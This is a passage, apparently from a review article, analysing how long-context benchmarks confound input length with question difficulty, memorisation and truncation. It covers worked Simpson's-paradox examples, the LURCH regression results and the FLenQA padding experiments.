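A short calculation shows how much such differences can matter. Let Y(l) be the score that a question would get if its input were l tokens long and everything needed for the answer stayed the same. Suppose that the questions in group A come with short inputs of s tokens and those in group B with long inputs of L tokens. The observed gap between the groups has two parts:

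observed gap = length effect + selection term

The three quantities are defined as follows, where "mean" is the average over a group:

- observed gap = mean of Y(L) in B − mean of Y(s) in A
- length effect = mean of Y(L) in B − mean of Y(s) in B
- selection term = mean of Y(s) in B − mean of Y(s) in A

The selection term is the difference in mean score there would be between the two groups if both had short inputs. Calculating either part requires the mean of Y(s) in B, which is the mean score on the long-document questions if their documents were short. A natural-text benchmark doesn't provide this mean because it has no short versions of its long documents.

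Suppose a benchmark has lookup questions, which need one fact, and integration questions, which combine facts from several places. Lookup questions make up 20% of the short inputs and 80% of the long ones. Longer inputs reduce accuracy from 95% to 90% on lookup and from 50% to 40% on integration. The overall score still rises from 59% to 80%, because the long inputs have more of the easier lookup questions.

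| Questions | Input length | Lookup accuracy | Integration accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 20% lookup, 80% integration | Short | 95% | 50% | 59% |
| Group B: 80% lookup, 20% integration | Long | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Group B, if its inputs were short | Short | 95% | 50% | 86% |

The length effect is 80 − 86 = −6 points, and the selection term is 86 − 59 = +27 points. The benchmark would report only the 59% and the 80%, so length would seem to raise accuracy by 21 points. Accuracy falls for both types of question, but the average rises because the easier type becomes more common. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

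The size of the length effect also depends on the mix of questions. If the researcher lengthened group A's inputs instead, its average would fall 9 points, from 59% to 50%, because group A has more integration questions, and scores on those drop most as inputs get longer. Even a correct measurement of the length effect therefore applies only to the set of questions used.

### The two parts in a test on novels

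Karpinska and colleagues found almost no relation between a book's length and a model's accuracy on it. For the six commercial models, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.05, and none was statistically significant. This could mean that length does not reduce accuracy, or that it does but the longer books were easier in other ways, which offset the effect.

Some of their other results help separate input length from task difficulty. In one experiment, GPT-4o received 50 excerpts that a search program had picked from the book, instead of the whole text. The excerpts averaged 285 words, so the input was about 14,000 words whether the book was long or short. Any change in accuracy between shorter and longer books must come from something other than input length.

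| Model and input | Books under 75,000 tokens | Books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book | 59.3% | 55.2% | −4.1 |
| GPT-4o, 50 excerpts | 51.9% | 47.9% | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 56.8% | 48.5% | −8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole book | 34.6% | 42.4% | +7.8 |

GPT-4o scored about 4 points lower on the longer books, whether it was given whole books or excerpts. The excerpts barely differed in length between shorter and longer books, so the claims about the longer books may have been a little harder. Scores on whole books alone would have made the drop look like a small effect of length. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that longer books tend to have more complex narratives. The evidence that the claims were harder is weak, however. The shorter books have only 81 pairs of claims, so chance alone could easily produce a 4-point drop, and the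 excerpts sometimes omit text needed to judge a claim.

The two Claude models and GPT-4o judged the same claims, but one Claude model did worse on the longer books and the other did better. If this isn't chance, the selection term differs between models, or length affects them differently. A correction worked out for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

For books above 180,000 tokens, GPT-4o given 50 excerpts got 68.8% of 64 pairs right, its best result in any length group. These claims were apparently easier than the ones about shorter books, at least for a method that relies on search. A model reading these books in full could therefore lose much accuracy because of their length and still score as well as it does on shorter books.

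Karpinska and colleagues also tested models on the same claims with shorter and longer inputs, using four collections of short stories. A model received either the one story that a claim was about, averaging 8,500 tokens, or the whole collection of 80,000 to 129,000 tokens. On the 25 pairs that every model could process at both lengths, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72% with the single story to 48% with the collection. Claude 3 Opus fell from 72% to 32%, while Gemini Flash 1.5 stayed at 48%. With only 25 pairs, each one counts for 4 percentage points, but Claude 3 Opus had a similar drop, from 63.8% to 37.7%, on the full set of 69 pairs.

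These drops don't necessarily contradict the near-zero correlations across books. The shortest book in NoCha has 49,000 tokens, so a model could lose most of its accuracy below that length, which the comparison between books doesn't cover. A collection also adds unrelated characters and plots, which may confuse a model more than extra chapters of one novel would.

### Cutting documents to fit

Truncation is a further problem because it removes information as well as length. In ZeroSCROLLS, the models could take in at most 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, so the researchers trimmed longer documents and added a note that the rest was missing. An average NarrativeQA document has 49,384 words, or very roughly 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, so even the models with the larger limit received little more than a tenth of it. In 30 of 200 NarrativeQA answers, GPT-4 replied that the text it was given did not contain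 the answer.

*ZeroSCROLLS* tested models with different input limits. Claude's average score rose from 36.3 with 4,096 tokens to 39.1 with 8,000. The average for Flan-T5, an open model, rose from 17.1 at the lowest limit to 29.9 at 8,192.

| Dataset | Average input (words) | Flan-T5, 4,096 tokens | Flan-T5, 8,192 tokens | Claude, 4,096 tokens | Claude, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1,749 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
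| Qasper | 3,531 | 46.5 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| QuALITY | 4,248 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| BookSumSort | 6,840 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 37.6 | 47.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 49,384 | 22.2 | 19.3 | 31.7 | 32.6 |

A typical MuSiQue input fits in 4,096 tokens, and raising the limit made almost no difference to either model. Most QuALITY texts are too long for 4,096 tokens but fit in 8,000, and Claude gained 8 points on them. It gained less than a point on NarrativeQA, probably because most of each document was still missing. The gains came largely from restoring text that the lower limit had cut.

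The improvement from giving models more of each document shows that the later parts contain useful information. Shaham and colleagues take it as a sign that the benchmark requires complex reasoning over long texts, but simple lookup questions would produce the same improvement if some of the answers were near the end.

A model's score can rise with a longer input even when the added length lowers its accuracy. Suppose a cookbook has 8,000 tokens, and the first half contains the evidence for 60 of 100 questions. Given only that half, a model correctly answers 95% of those 60 questions and none of the others, so it scores 57. Given the whole book, it has the evidence for all 100 questions, but the longer input lowers its accuracy on the original 60 from 95% to 90%. It also answers 90% of the other 40 correctly, so its score rises to 90.

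A score that falls as the input limit rises is easier to interpret. Flan-T5's NarrativeQA score dropped from 22.2 to 19.3 when the model received twice as much text. If the additional information did no harm, the added length must have lowered the score by at least 2.9 points, apart from chance variation. This is plausible for Flan-T5, which was trained on much shorter texts.

Different input limits also distort comparisons between models. Claude finished 5.1 points ahead of ChatGPT on ZeroSCROLLS, but ChatGPT accepted only 4,096 tokens. With Claude held to the same limit, the lead shrinks to 2.3 points, so more than half of the original lead came from Claude receiving more text.

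In InfiniteBench, Zhang and colleagues shortened inputs that were too long by removing the middle and joining the two ends, because they assumed that important information such as instructions and book titles is usually at the beginning or end. The Chinese novels in Zh.QA average more than two million tokens, so GPT-4, with its window of 128,000, could receive only about 6% of an average one. It scored 23.06 on Zh.QA and 22.22 on En.QA, where the novels average 192,600 tokens. GPT-4 received at most 128,000 tokens of any novel, so these scores do not show how it would be affected by a tenfold increase in input length.

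Zhang and colleagues tested how scores change with length, but only on some of the generated tasks, where performance generally fell as the inputs grew. In a retrieval task, a researcher can shorten the irrelevant text alone, so the change in score is close to a pure length effect. This method would not work for Math.Calc, because a shorter calculation also has fewer steps, and removing chapters from a novel could remove the answer. The paper's conclusion that models degrade significantly on long inputs is general, but all its evidence for a decline with length comes from generated text.

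Other benchmarks have different ways of handling documents that are too long for a model's window. Du and colleagues count any novel that doesn't fit as a failure. One version of the open model Qwen3-235B, with a window of 32,000 tokens, scored zero when it had to read whole novels, so its score doesn't measure how well it would handle a novel that fit. Karpinska and colleagues leave out the books that don't fit, so GPT-4o judged 617 pairs of claims and Claude 3 Opus judged 937. To compare the models fairly, they also report results on 354 pairs that all six commercial models processed.

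Most documents in both benchmarks now fit into the million-token windows of leading models, but the average Zh.QA novel is still about twice that length.

### Answers known from training

Researchers check how much a model remembers by asking the questions without the documents, a method called closed-book testing.

In *NovelQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions about well-known novels, GPT-4 correctly answered 60.94% of the multiple-choice questions without the text, and Claude 2.1 correctly answered 51.77%. When they had to write the answers themselves, they still scored 34.30% and 22.36%. Memory matters less for some of the datasets in ZeroSCROLLS. *LongBench* (2023) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 on NarrativeQA without the documents and 23.6 with them. On MuSiQue, it scored 15.0 without the Wikipedia paragraphs and 26.9 with them, so it could get more than half of that score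 without reading them.

Memorised answers make the length effect look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, those answers stay correct at every length, and only the other questions can show a loss:

change in overall score = (1 − k) × change in score on the questions it does not know

GPT-4's 60.94% on NovelQA includes lucky guesses. If guesses are right a quarter of the time, GPT-4 knew about 48% of the answers. A 20-point loss on the other 52% of questions would then lower its overall score by only about 10 points.

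Memory can also affect the selection term. If the longer novels in a benchmark are more famous, models will know more of the answers about them, and long inputs will seem easier. The opposite happens if the shorter novels are more famous. In NoCha, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the pairs about *The Great Gatsby* right, compared with 55.3% for books that were not classics. Only 15 pairs are about *The Great Gatsby*, so this is weak evidence at most.

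InfiniteBench changed names in its novels, but when Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts, it identified both the original novels and the replaced names. They used newly published books instead. This avoids the problem only temporarily, because later models may have trained on the books or on reviews of them.

Newer benchmarks remove questions that models can answer without the text. Du and colleagues generated 11,584 questions and discarded every question that any of four leading models answered correctly without the novel. After this and two other filters, 1,124 questions remained, and the best model answered 11.7% of them without the text. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, is less strict and flags a question only when at least two of three models answer it correctly without the text.

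Filtering out questions that models can answer without the document makes scores depend on the input, but it can change the mix of questions again. Models are more likely to know the central events of a famous book than its minor details, so the remaining questions are probably more obscure. If famous books lose more questions than little-known ones, and fame is related to length, the filter adds to the selection term. The filter also removes only questions that the filtering models can answer from memory, and a newer model may know more.

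Memorization is not a serious problem in every natural-text benchmark. In *LongBench v2* (2024), most models scored between 25% and 30% without the documents, about the same as random guessing. *LongBench* proposes subtracting the score without the document from the score with it. The difference shows how much a model gains from the document, but not whether it would gain more from a shorter one.

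### What natural documents can still show

Scores on natural documents can limit how large the effect of length could be, even though they can't measure it. If a model answers 80% of the questions about long documents correctly, length lowered its accuracy by at most 20 points, because its accuracy on short versions can't exceed 100%. Higher scores give tighter limits. GPT-4.1 scored 97% on En.MC in Mai and Attia's comparison, so its loss on those questions was at most 3 points. However, it may have answered some of them from memory, and a model that answers from memory would show little loss at any length.

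A researcher can also turn some natural questions into a controlled test by presenting the paragraph that contains the answer, first alone and then with padding around it, much as Karpinska and colleagues did with the short stories. Qin and colleagues, whose study used natural questions, recommend this kind of experiment as a follow-up.

No such experiment is possible for summaries of whole books, because a longer book needs a different summary. Y(s) in the calculation above is therefore undefined for this task, not just unmeasured. A researcher could add unrelated text after a short story and ask for a summary of the story alone, but that would show the effect of the unrelated text rather than the effect of a longer plot.

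*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accepts that natural tasks are authentic but considers them too complex for controlled studies. It also notes that human-written questions are fixed once the annotators finish. It classifies the natural tasks in InfiniteBench as neither configurable nor extendable, meaning researchers can't adjust a property such as the number of distractors or produce the same task at a new length.

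These benchmarks can be defended as tests of practical work on long texts rather than of the effect of length. *ZeroSCROLLS* starts from the need for commercial models to work on long texts such as scientific documents and conversation histories, and Zhang and colleagues mention extracting information from documents and analysing software. For these purposes, it helps that length and difficulty vary together as they do in real documents. An agency that wants a model to summarise its reports will learn more from a test on similar reports than from one that hides a short fact in unrelated text, provided that the scoring rewards good summaries.

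The reply is convincing for choosing a model, but not for claims about length. Du and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with long inputs, but some of their questions might be hard even for a model given only the relevant chapters. The cause also affects whether the agency should split its reports into chapters. Splitting them might produce better summaries if length is the problem, but if the material itself is hard to summarise, it would not help and could separate facts that belong together.

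## Statistical comparisons of natural questions

Researchers can leave natural documents and questions unchanged, measure how the questions differ, and account for those differences when comparing scores. The simplest studies group questions by input length. Later studies also measure how much evidence each question needs and where that evidence appears, so they can compare questions that are similar in these respects but differ in length.

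### Scores by length band

*LongBench v2* has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to two million words. It reports separate scores for short documents (under 32,000 words), medium ones (32,000 to 128,000) and long ones (over 128,000). Random guessing would score 25%. The human scores come from experts who could search within the documents and give up after 15 minutes.

| | Short (180 questions) | Medium (215 questions) | Long (108 questions) |
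|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| o1-preview | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.4% | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.1% | 27.4% | 24.1% |

These scores do not fall steadily with length. The experts did worst on short documents, scoring 12 points lower than on medium ones, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large with this many questions. OpenAI's o1-preview and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did worst on medium documents. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy with each increase in length, though GPT-4o lost less than a point between short and medium.

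The mix of question types differs between length bands. Experts correctly answered 22% of questions about sets of academic papers (median length 27,000 words) and 89% of questions about a user's chats with an assistant (median 77,000 words). *LongBench v2* says its models show no steady decline because of this changing mix, and it advises comparing models only within a band. Even within a band, a model that leads on long documents may just be better at the tasks common among them, such as questions about software. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which uses LongBench v2 to test a training method, also notes that the benchmark's design does not control length and difficulty independently.

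Screening may also have made the questions in the long band easier. The researchers sent a question back for revision if three models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. The three models had windows of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer. An easy question about a very long document could therefore pass if the models never received the relevant passage and the reviewer took more than three minutes to find it. The same question about a short document would probably have been sent back.

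On CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten leading models did solve a consistently smaller share of tasks as inputs grew. The benchmark's 500 contexts contain knowledge that models are unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country, and its tasks require a model to apply that knowledge. A model solves a task only if its answer passes every item on a checklist, which averages about 17 items. On average, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate dropped the most, by over 20% (apparently percentage points) between inputs of up to 15,000 tokens and inputs above 120,000.

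The mix of tasks again changes with length. In the category with the longest inputs, which average 16,700 tokens, models must discover regularities in data or reason within a simulation. This category is also the hardest, with an average solving rate of 11.8%. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these tasks but 25.3% of those that apply specialist knowledge, whose inputs average 8,300 tokens. The longest band is also puzzling, because Dou and colleagues report that the benchmark's longest input is 65,000 tokens. They have no human scores, which might have shown whether people also find the longer tasks harder.

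A balanced design can remove differences in task mix between input lengths. For *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected five questions for every combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so each length has 250 questions with the same mix of tasks and languages. Most models still scored lower on longer inputs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 74.50 at 8,000 tokens to 71.77 at 256,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding length within this range is no longer a useful stress test for the best models.

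The balance doesn't make the questions equally hard. One task is to find every misspelled word in a text, and a longer text usually has more of them, which would make the decline look steeper. The selection of questions may have had the opposite effect. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions, and Chen and colleagues considered a question challenging if at least one of the five got it wrong. A model like these might get a question about a 256,000-token document wrong because of the document's length, but a question about an 8,000-token document has to be hard in itself. The short bands may therefore contain harder questions, which would flatten the curve, especially for the five models themselves.

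Chen and colleagues also compared questions that depend on one part of a document with questions that require information from all over it. Both kinds have the same mix of lengths. Models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower when they had to combine information from the whole document. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores at the shortest and longest lengths differed by only 2.7 points.

### From scope and dispersion to numbers

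Goldman and colleagues' terms "scope" and "dispersion" describe differences of this kind. Dispersion is higher when the wording obscures the information, when more unneeded text separates its parts, or when the document states it in fewer places. Goldman and colleagues placed existing tasks on a chart with these two axes. Needle tests are low on both. Questions that combine several facts have higher dispersion but usually small scope. The tasks with the largest scope are artificial ones, such as finding the most common words in a text, where nothing is hard to locate. Few tasks have both large scope and high dispersion, a combination they consider the most informative test of long-input ability.

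They acknowledge that the chart is based on subjective judgement. They also chose not to fix a unit for scope, which a researcher could count in tokens, sentences or table cells. Their vocabulary can explain why two tasks of equal length differ, but a statistical comparison needs a number for every question.

*Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?* (Yang, 2024) uses a method called Dolce to test which pieces of a document are enough for a model to answer a question. Dolce divides the document into units, usually sentences, and samples unbroken stretches of different lengths. A model, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, tries to answer from each stretch and may reply that it doesn't know. From the results, Dolce estimates λ, the length of the shortest stretch that suffices, and k, the number of places in the document where such a stretch occurs.

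The estimate relies on how quickly success rises with the length of the sample. Suppose a document has L sentences, and one stretch of λ sentences, equally likely to be anywhere, is enough for the answer. A sample of C sentences then contains the whole stretch with probability

(C − λ + 1) / (L − λ + 1)

For a 100-sentence document and 20-sentence samples, the probability is 20% if λ is 1, about 12% if λ is 10, and about 1% if λ is 20. So if a model almost never succeeds with short samples, the question probably has a high λ.

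Real models don't follow this pattern exactly because they sometimes guess correctly, remember the answer or misread a sufficient passage. In one of Yang's examples, the model gives some correct answers from a single unit, stops giving wrong ones at 20 units, and is always right at 100. The true λ could be anywhere from 1 to 20. Dolce therefore treats each answer as coming either from background noise or from an ideal reader who succeeds when the sample contains enough to answer the question. It picks the values of λ and k that make the observed answers most probable.

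Yang applied the method to 44 tasks, including most of those in ZeroSCROLLS. Even one dataset can contain very different questions, as these examples from QuALITY show:

| Question about a story | λ (sentences) | k | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why might someone not want to live in its universe? | 1 | 100 | Easy |
| In what sense was Korvin "unconscious" during his language lessons? | 1 | 1 | Retrieval |
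| Why would Tom Dorr frame Asa Graybar for stealing an egg? | 50 | 1 | Balanced |
| About how many sentences does the story have? | Whole text | 1 | Holistic understanding |

Dolce's samples are unbroken, so λ mixes scope with dispersion. A question that needs only two sentences can have a λ close to the length of a novel if they are at opposite ends of it. A high λ can also mean that the document doesn't contain the answer. Dolce assigned the maximum λ to a question about whether the property company JLL has a larger market share in leasing than in capital markets, although the transcript gives neither share.

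The result also depends on the model. When Yang repeated the analysis with another Google model, PaLM 2-S, the two models' rankings of questions had a median correlation of 0.43 for λ and 0.41 for k, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dolce can therefore give a rough idea of what a task requires, but its values for single questions are uncertain.

### Information coverage

Another approach is to ask a model directly which parts of a document a question needs. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, divide each input into chunks of at most 512 tokens and have GPT-4o judge whether each chunk is necessary. Information coverage is the proportion of chunks that it marks:

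information coverage = necessary chunks / all chunks

By this measure, ZeroSCROLLS has an average coverage of 56.1% and InfiniteBench 16.5%. InfiniteBench questions can still require more reading if their inputs are longer. At those rates, a 10,000-token ZeroSCROLLS input would contain 5,610 necessary tokens, and a 200,000-token InfiniteBench input would contain 33,000. Coverage is the share of the input that matters, so it differs from scope, which Goldman and colleagues define as an absolute quantity.

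Lee and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called ETHIC, to have high coverage. Its coverage averages 91.0%, and its tasks include listing every character named in a book, summarising every section, restoring shuffled summaries to their original order, and finding all the documents that share a particular connection. The researchers also wrote low-coverage questions about the same documents and gave both sets to GPT-4o mini, which consistently did better on the low-coverage questions. Because the documents are the same, their length and language cannot explain the gap.

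The tasks still differ in answer length as well as coverage. Listing every character takes a much longer answer than naming one, and models often got stuck repeating themselves. In GPT-4o's lists, 90.9% of the short sequences of words were repetitions. Some of the lost points therefore reflect difficulty writing long answers rather than difficulty reading the input.

The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' finding about length. GPT-4o mini's scores fell on both kinds of question as inputs grew, but more on the high-coverage ones. A longer book usually has more characters to list, so the required answer grows with the input. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of input length and answer length. They also warn that judging chunks one at a time can miss evidence that matters only in combination with another passage.

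### How LURCH measures a question

Qin and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure scope, dispersion and reasoning depth in natural questions. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17 to form the LURCH benchmark. The inputs are in English and contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. DocFinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA (Wikipedia articles) and SciTrek (scientific papers) together supply 71% of the questions, and InfiniteBench supplies another 735.

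The researchers removed sources that mainly ask for single facts, and questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the document. If a source did not mark the evidence for its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the document for relevant passages, and the researchers expanded each one to its full paragraph or table. They kept the question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash then answered it correctly from these passages alone in all three attempts.

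This last check makes the questions easier to compare. If a question passes, a capable model can answer it from a short input, so a failure on the full document is more likely to come from difficulty finding or using the evidence there. The questions may still differ in difficulty for other models, and the check does not apply to sources that came with their own evidence.

The three measures use L, the number of tokens in the input; S, the number of evidence tokens; and H, the number of tokens from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last.

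- scope = S / L
- dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)
- reasoning depth = the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps

Dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last evidence passages. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if the evidence begins at the first token and ends at the last.

Suppose a cookbook has 100,000 tokens, and the question is whether the plum cake or the apple cake bakes longer. Each recipe takes 500 tokens, and 39,600 tokens of other recipes lie between them. S is 1,000 and H is 40,600, so scope is 1,000/100,000, or 1%, and dispersion is 39,600/99,000, or 0.40. Depth is 2: looking up the baking times, then comparing them. Adding 100,000 tokens of padding changes the first two measures:

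| Version of the cookbook | Input length | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.40 | 2 |
| Padding after the second recipe | 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 2 |
| Padding between the recipes | 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.70 | 2 |

Most LURCH questions need very little of their input. The median input has 103,000 tokens, and the median scope is 0.66%. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block, and the rest have a median dispersion of 0.39. About 65% require at least two dependent steps.

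### What the regression found

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B on every question. Each model answered three times, and the average of the three results is its score for that question. The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how scores vary with one property while the other measured properties stay the same:

expected score = σ(a + m + b₁ × length + b₂ × scope + b₃ × dispersion + b₄ × depth)

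Here a is a baseline for the source of the question, m is a baseline for the model, and the four b values are the estimated coefficients. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the expected score between 0 and 1. Length and the other three properties enter as logarithms on a common scale. Each source has its own baseline, so the regression does not attribute a source's difficulty to the length of its documents.

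To make the coefficients easier to interpret, Qin and colleagues calculated how the predicted score changes when a property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source. For example, if the middle half of a source's inputs ran from 80,000 to 130,000 tokens, they would compare the predicted scores at those two lengths.

| Property | Change in predicted score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
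|---|---|---|
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

All four changes are small, but their intervals exclude zero. The average change for depth includes many zeros, because the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same in eight sources. In the other nine sources, the change is −3.02 points for depth and −2.12 for length.

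The averages also hide a difference between models. Greater scope is associated with lower scores for three of them, but with a score 1.55 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The interval for that estimate, 0.42 to 2.68, excludes zero too.

A second set of regressions allowed the association between length and score to vary with each of the other properties. The table gives the change in predicted score between the 25th and 75th percentiles of length, first for questions low on each property, then for those high on it.

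| Property | Change with length when the property is low | Change with length when the property is high |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Greater length goes with a larger loss when the evidence is extensive or widely scattered. The difference for depth could be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues also examined combinations of properties. Questions low on both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their source and model, while those high on both scored 2.9 points below it. Questions with high dispersion and high depth scored lowest, 8.0 points below average, but 62% of them come from SciTrek. Among high-dispersion questions, deeper ones scored 6.7 points lower than shallower ones, but the gap shrinks to 0.8 points without SciTrek.

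The paper also reports that questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with an extreme value on just one. Scores for the two groups are 5.4 and 2.8 points below average, respectively. This finding is tentative because the groups have only 164 and 345 questions, so their confidence intervals overlap considerably.

### How far the LURCH results go

The study estimates that performance falls with length by 2.01 points when evidence is dispersed and by 1.13 points when it is localised. The difference of less than one point is detectable, but it hardly fits the abstract's description of performance that degrades "sharply" in the first case and stays relatively stable in the second.

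Accuracy losses might be larger over a wider range of lengths. The estimates compare only the 25th and 75th percentiles of length within each source, and many sources contain documents of similar length. Only 34% of the questions have inputs that could double in length and stay within the range found in the same source. LURCH also has no inputs below 32,000 tokens, so it cannot measure how much accuracy a model loses as the input grows from a page to a short book.

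Length adds less than scope, dispersion and depth to predictions of which questions a model will get wrong, and most of the variation between questions remains unexplained even with all four. Qin and colleagues tested several versions of the regression on questions not used to fit it. Using only the source and the model reduced prediction error by 5.77% compared with always predicting the average score. Adding length brought the reduction to 5.83%, and also adding scope, dispersion and depth brought it to 6.38%.

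The −1.66-point estimate for length compares inputs with the same scope. Because scope is a share of the input, the longer input in this comparison also has proportionally more evidence. Padding adds length but no evidence, so padding that doubles the input halves its scope, as in the cookbook example. In the regression, the extra length lowers the predicted score, but the drop in scope raises it and offsets part of the loss. The position of the padding also changes dispersion, which affects the score too, so the −1.66 points do not estimate the net effect of padding.

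Qin and colleagues checked part of this problem by replacing scope with the number of evidence tokens, which padding doesn't change. The loss associated with length was still larger when there was more evidence, so the definition of scope alone doesn't explain that pattern. The check doesn't test the separate estimates of −1.66 for length and −2.14 for scope.

Reasoning depth is harder to measure than the position of a passage. Given each question, its evidence and the correct answer, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra separately reconstructed the reasoning steps. They agreed on the depth for 65.6% of the questions, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.48. Two people reviewed 40 of the reconstructions without knowing which model had produced them. On the 20 questions where the depths differed, one reviewer preferred Gemini's version 14 times, while the other found both versions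 acceptable for 18. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's depths throughout. Random measurement errors usually weaken the apparent connection between depth and scores, so depth may matter more than estimated.

The measure of evidence is approximate too. For questions without marked evidence, it counts a whole table even if the question needs only one number from it. The layout of a financial document can therefore increase a question's scope.

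A regression can adjust only for properties that someone has measured. LURCH does not measure distractors, obscure wording, or how often a document repeats the needed fact. A longer financial report may come from a company with more divisions, and so contain more figures that look like the right one. The regression would attribute the resulting errors to length. The adjustment therefore removes some of the selection term described earlier, but leaves an unknown amount in the estimated length effect.

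Qin and colleagues call their results associations rather than causal effects, and they leave causal tests to experiments that change only the text around the evidence.

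## Padding experiments: the same question in a longer input

A padding experiment provides the comparison that natural documents lack. A researcher takes a question that a model can answer from a short text, adds irrelevant text, and asks the question again. Because the questions are the same at both lengths, the selection term in the earlier calculation is zero and the whole change in score comes from the added text. That change may also reflect the added text's topic and style, or a shift in where the evidence appears in the input, so careful experiments vary these properties as well as length.

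Reusing the questions also lets researchers compare a model's answers to each question with and without padding, which can reveal changes that the average scores hide. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right without padding and 80 with it, it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 5.

### The design of FLenQA

Levy and colleagues built the Flexible Length Question Answering dataset (FLenQA) to isolate the effect of input length. They kept the evidence constant, controlled its position, and made every question depend on two facts together, so that a model could not work through the text piece by piece as it can when summarising. They also required each paragraph to be coherent, so that the inputs would resemble ones a user might submit.

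FLenQA has three true-or-false tasks with 100 base items each, half of them true.

| Task | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone Relations | Julie is younger than Julian; Samantha is younger than Julie | Is Samantha younger than Julian? |
| People in Rooms | John's living room has a marble floor; Ethan is in John's living room | Is Ethan in a room with a marble floor? |
| Simplified Ruletaker | Erin is furry; Erin is good; a rule says that anything big and good is tall | Does it follow that Erin is tall? |

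The answer to the last question is "false", because nothing states that Erin is big. GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and the researchers checked the results. The shortest version consists of the two paragraphs and the question, about 250 tokens in total. Padding extends it to about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

Levy and colleagues compared three kinds of padding. Duplicate padding repeats the two evidence paragraphs in turn until the input is long enough. Similar padding consists of paragraphs from other items of the same task, excluding any that mention the same people or rooms. Book padding is a continuous passage from a large collection of books. The researchers also varied where they put the two evidence paragraphs, either placing them side by side at the start, in the middle or at the end, or separating them and placing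 them at random.

### What FLenQA found

The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Their average accuracy fell from 0.92 on the shortest inputs to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, which is far below the maximum input length of any of the models. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models lost more than half of their margin over guessing.

Accuracy fell for every model even with duplicate padding, where every paragraph is evidence and the model doesn't have to search for it. This is FLenQA's best evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, though an input that repeats the same two paragraphs a dozen times is unlike normal text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with duplicates than with irrelevant text.

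Padding with book text usually hurt performance more than padding with similar text. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since fiction should be easier for a model to ignore than more paragraphs of the same kind. They had removed the similar paragraphs most likely to cause confusion, which may explain why that padding did relatively little damage, but not why the book text did more.

Most models also did better when the two evidence paragraphs were adjacent, and often best when both came at the end. Accuracy dropped very sharply when the paragraphs were separated. Adjacent paragraphs stay together as the input grows, so the results for them are closer to a pure length effect. Accuracy still fell in this condition, mainly beyond 500 tokens. Levy and colleagues did not systematically vary the distance between the paragraphs.

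Some of the lost points came from models that stopped following instructions. As inputs grew, some models replied more often that the text did not contain enough information, which counted as a wrong answer, and some became biased towards "false". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised most scores, but they usually still fell about as steeply with length. The exception was GPT-4, which gained more from reasoning as inputs grew. On longer inputs, models more often gave the answer before the reasoning or left one of the two facts out of the reasoning, and both problems were associated with wrong answers.

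On the FLenQA texts, next-word accuracy rose with input length while accuracy on the questions fell, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. This casts doubt on the popular practice among developers of using next-word prediction, in place of tests like FLenQA, as evidence that a model can use long inputs.

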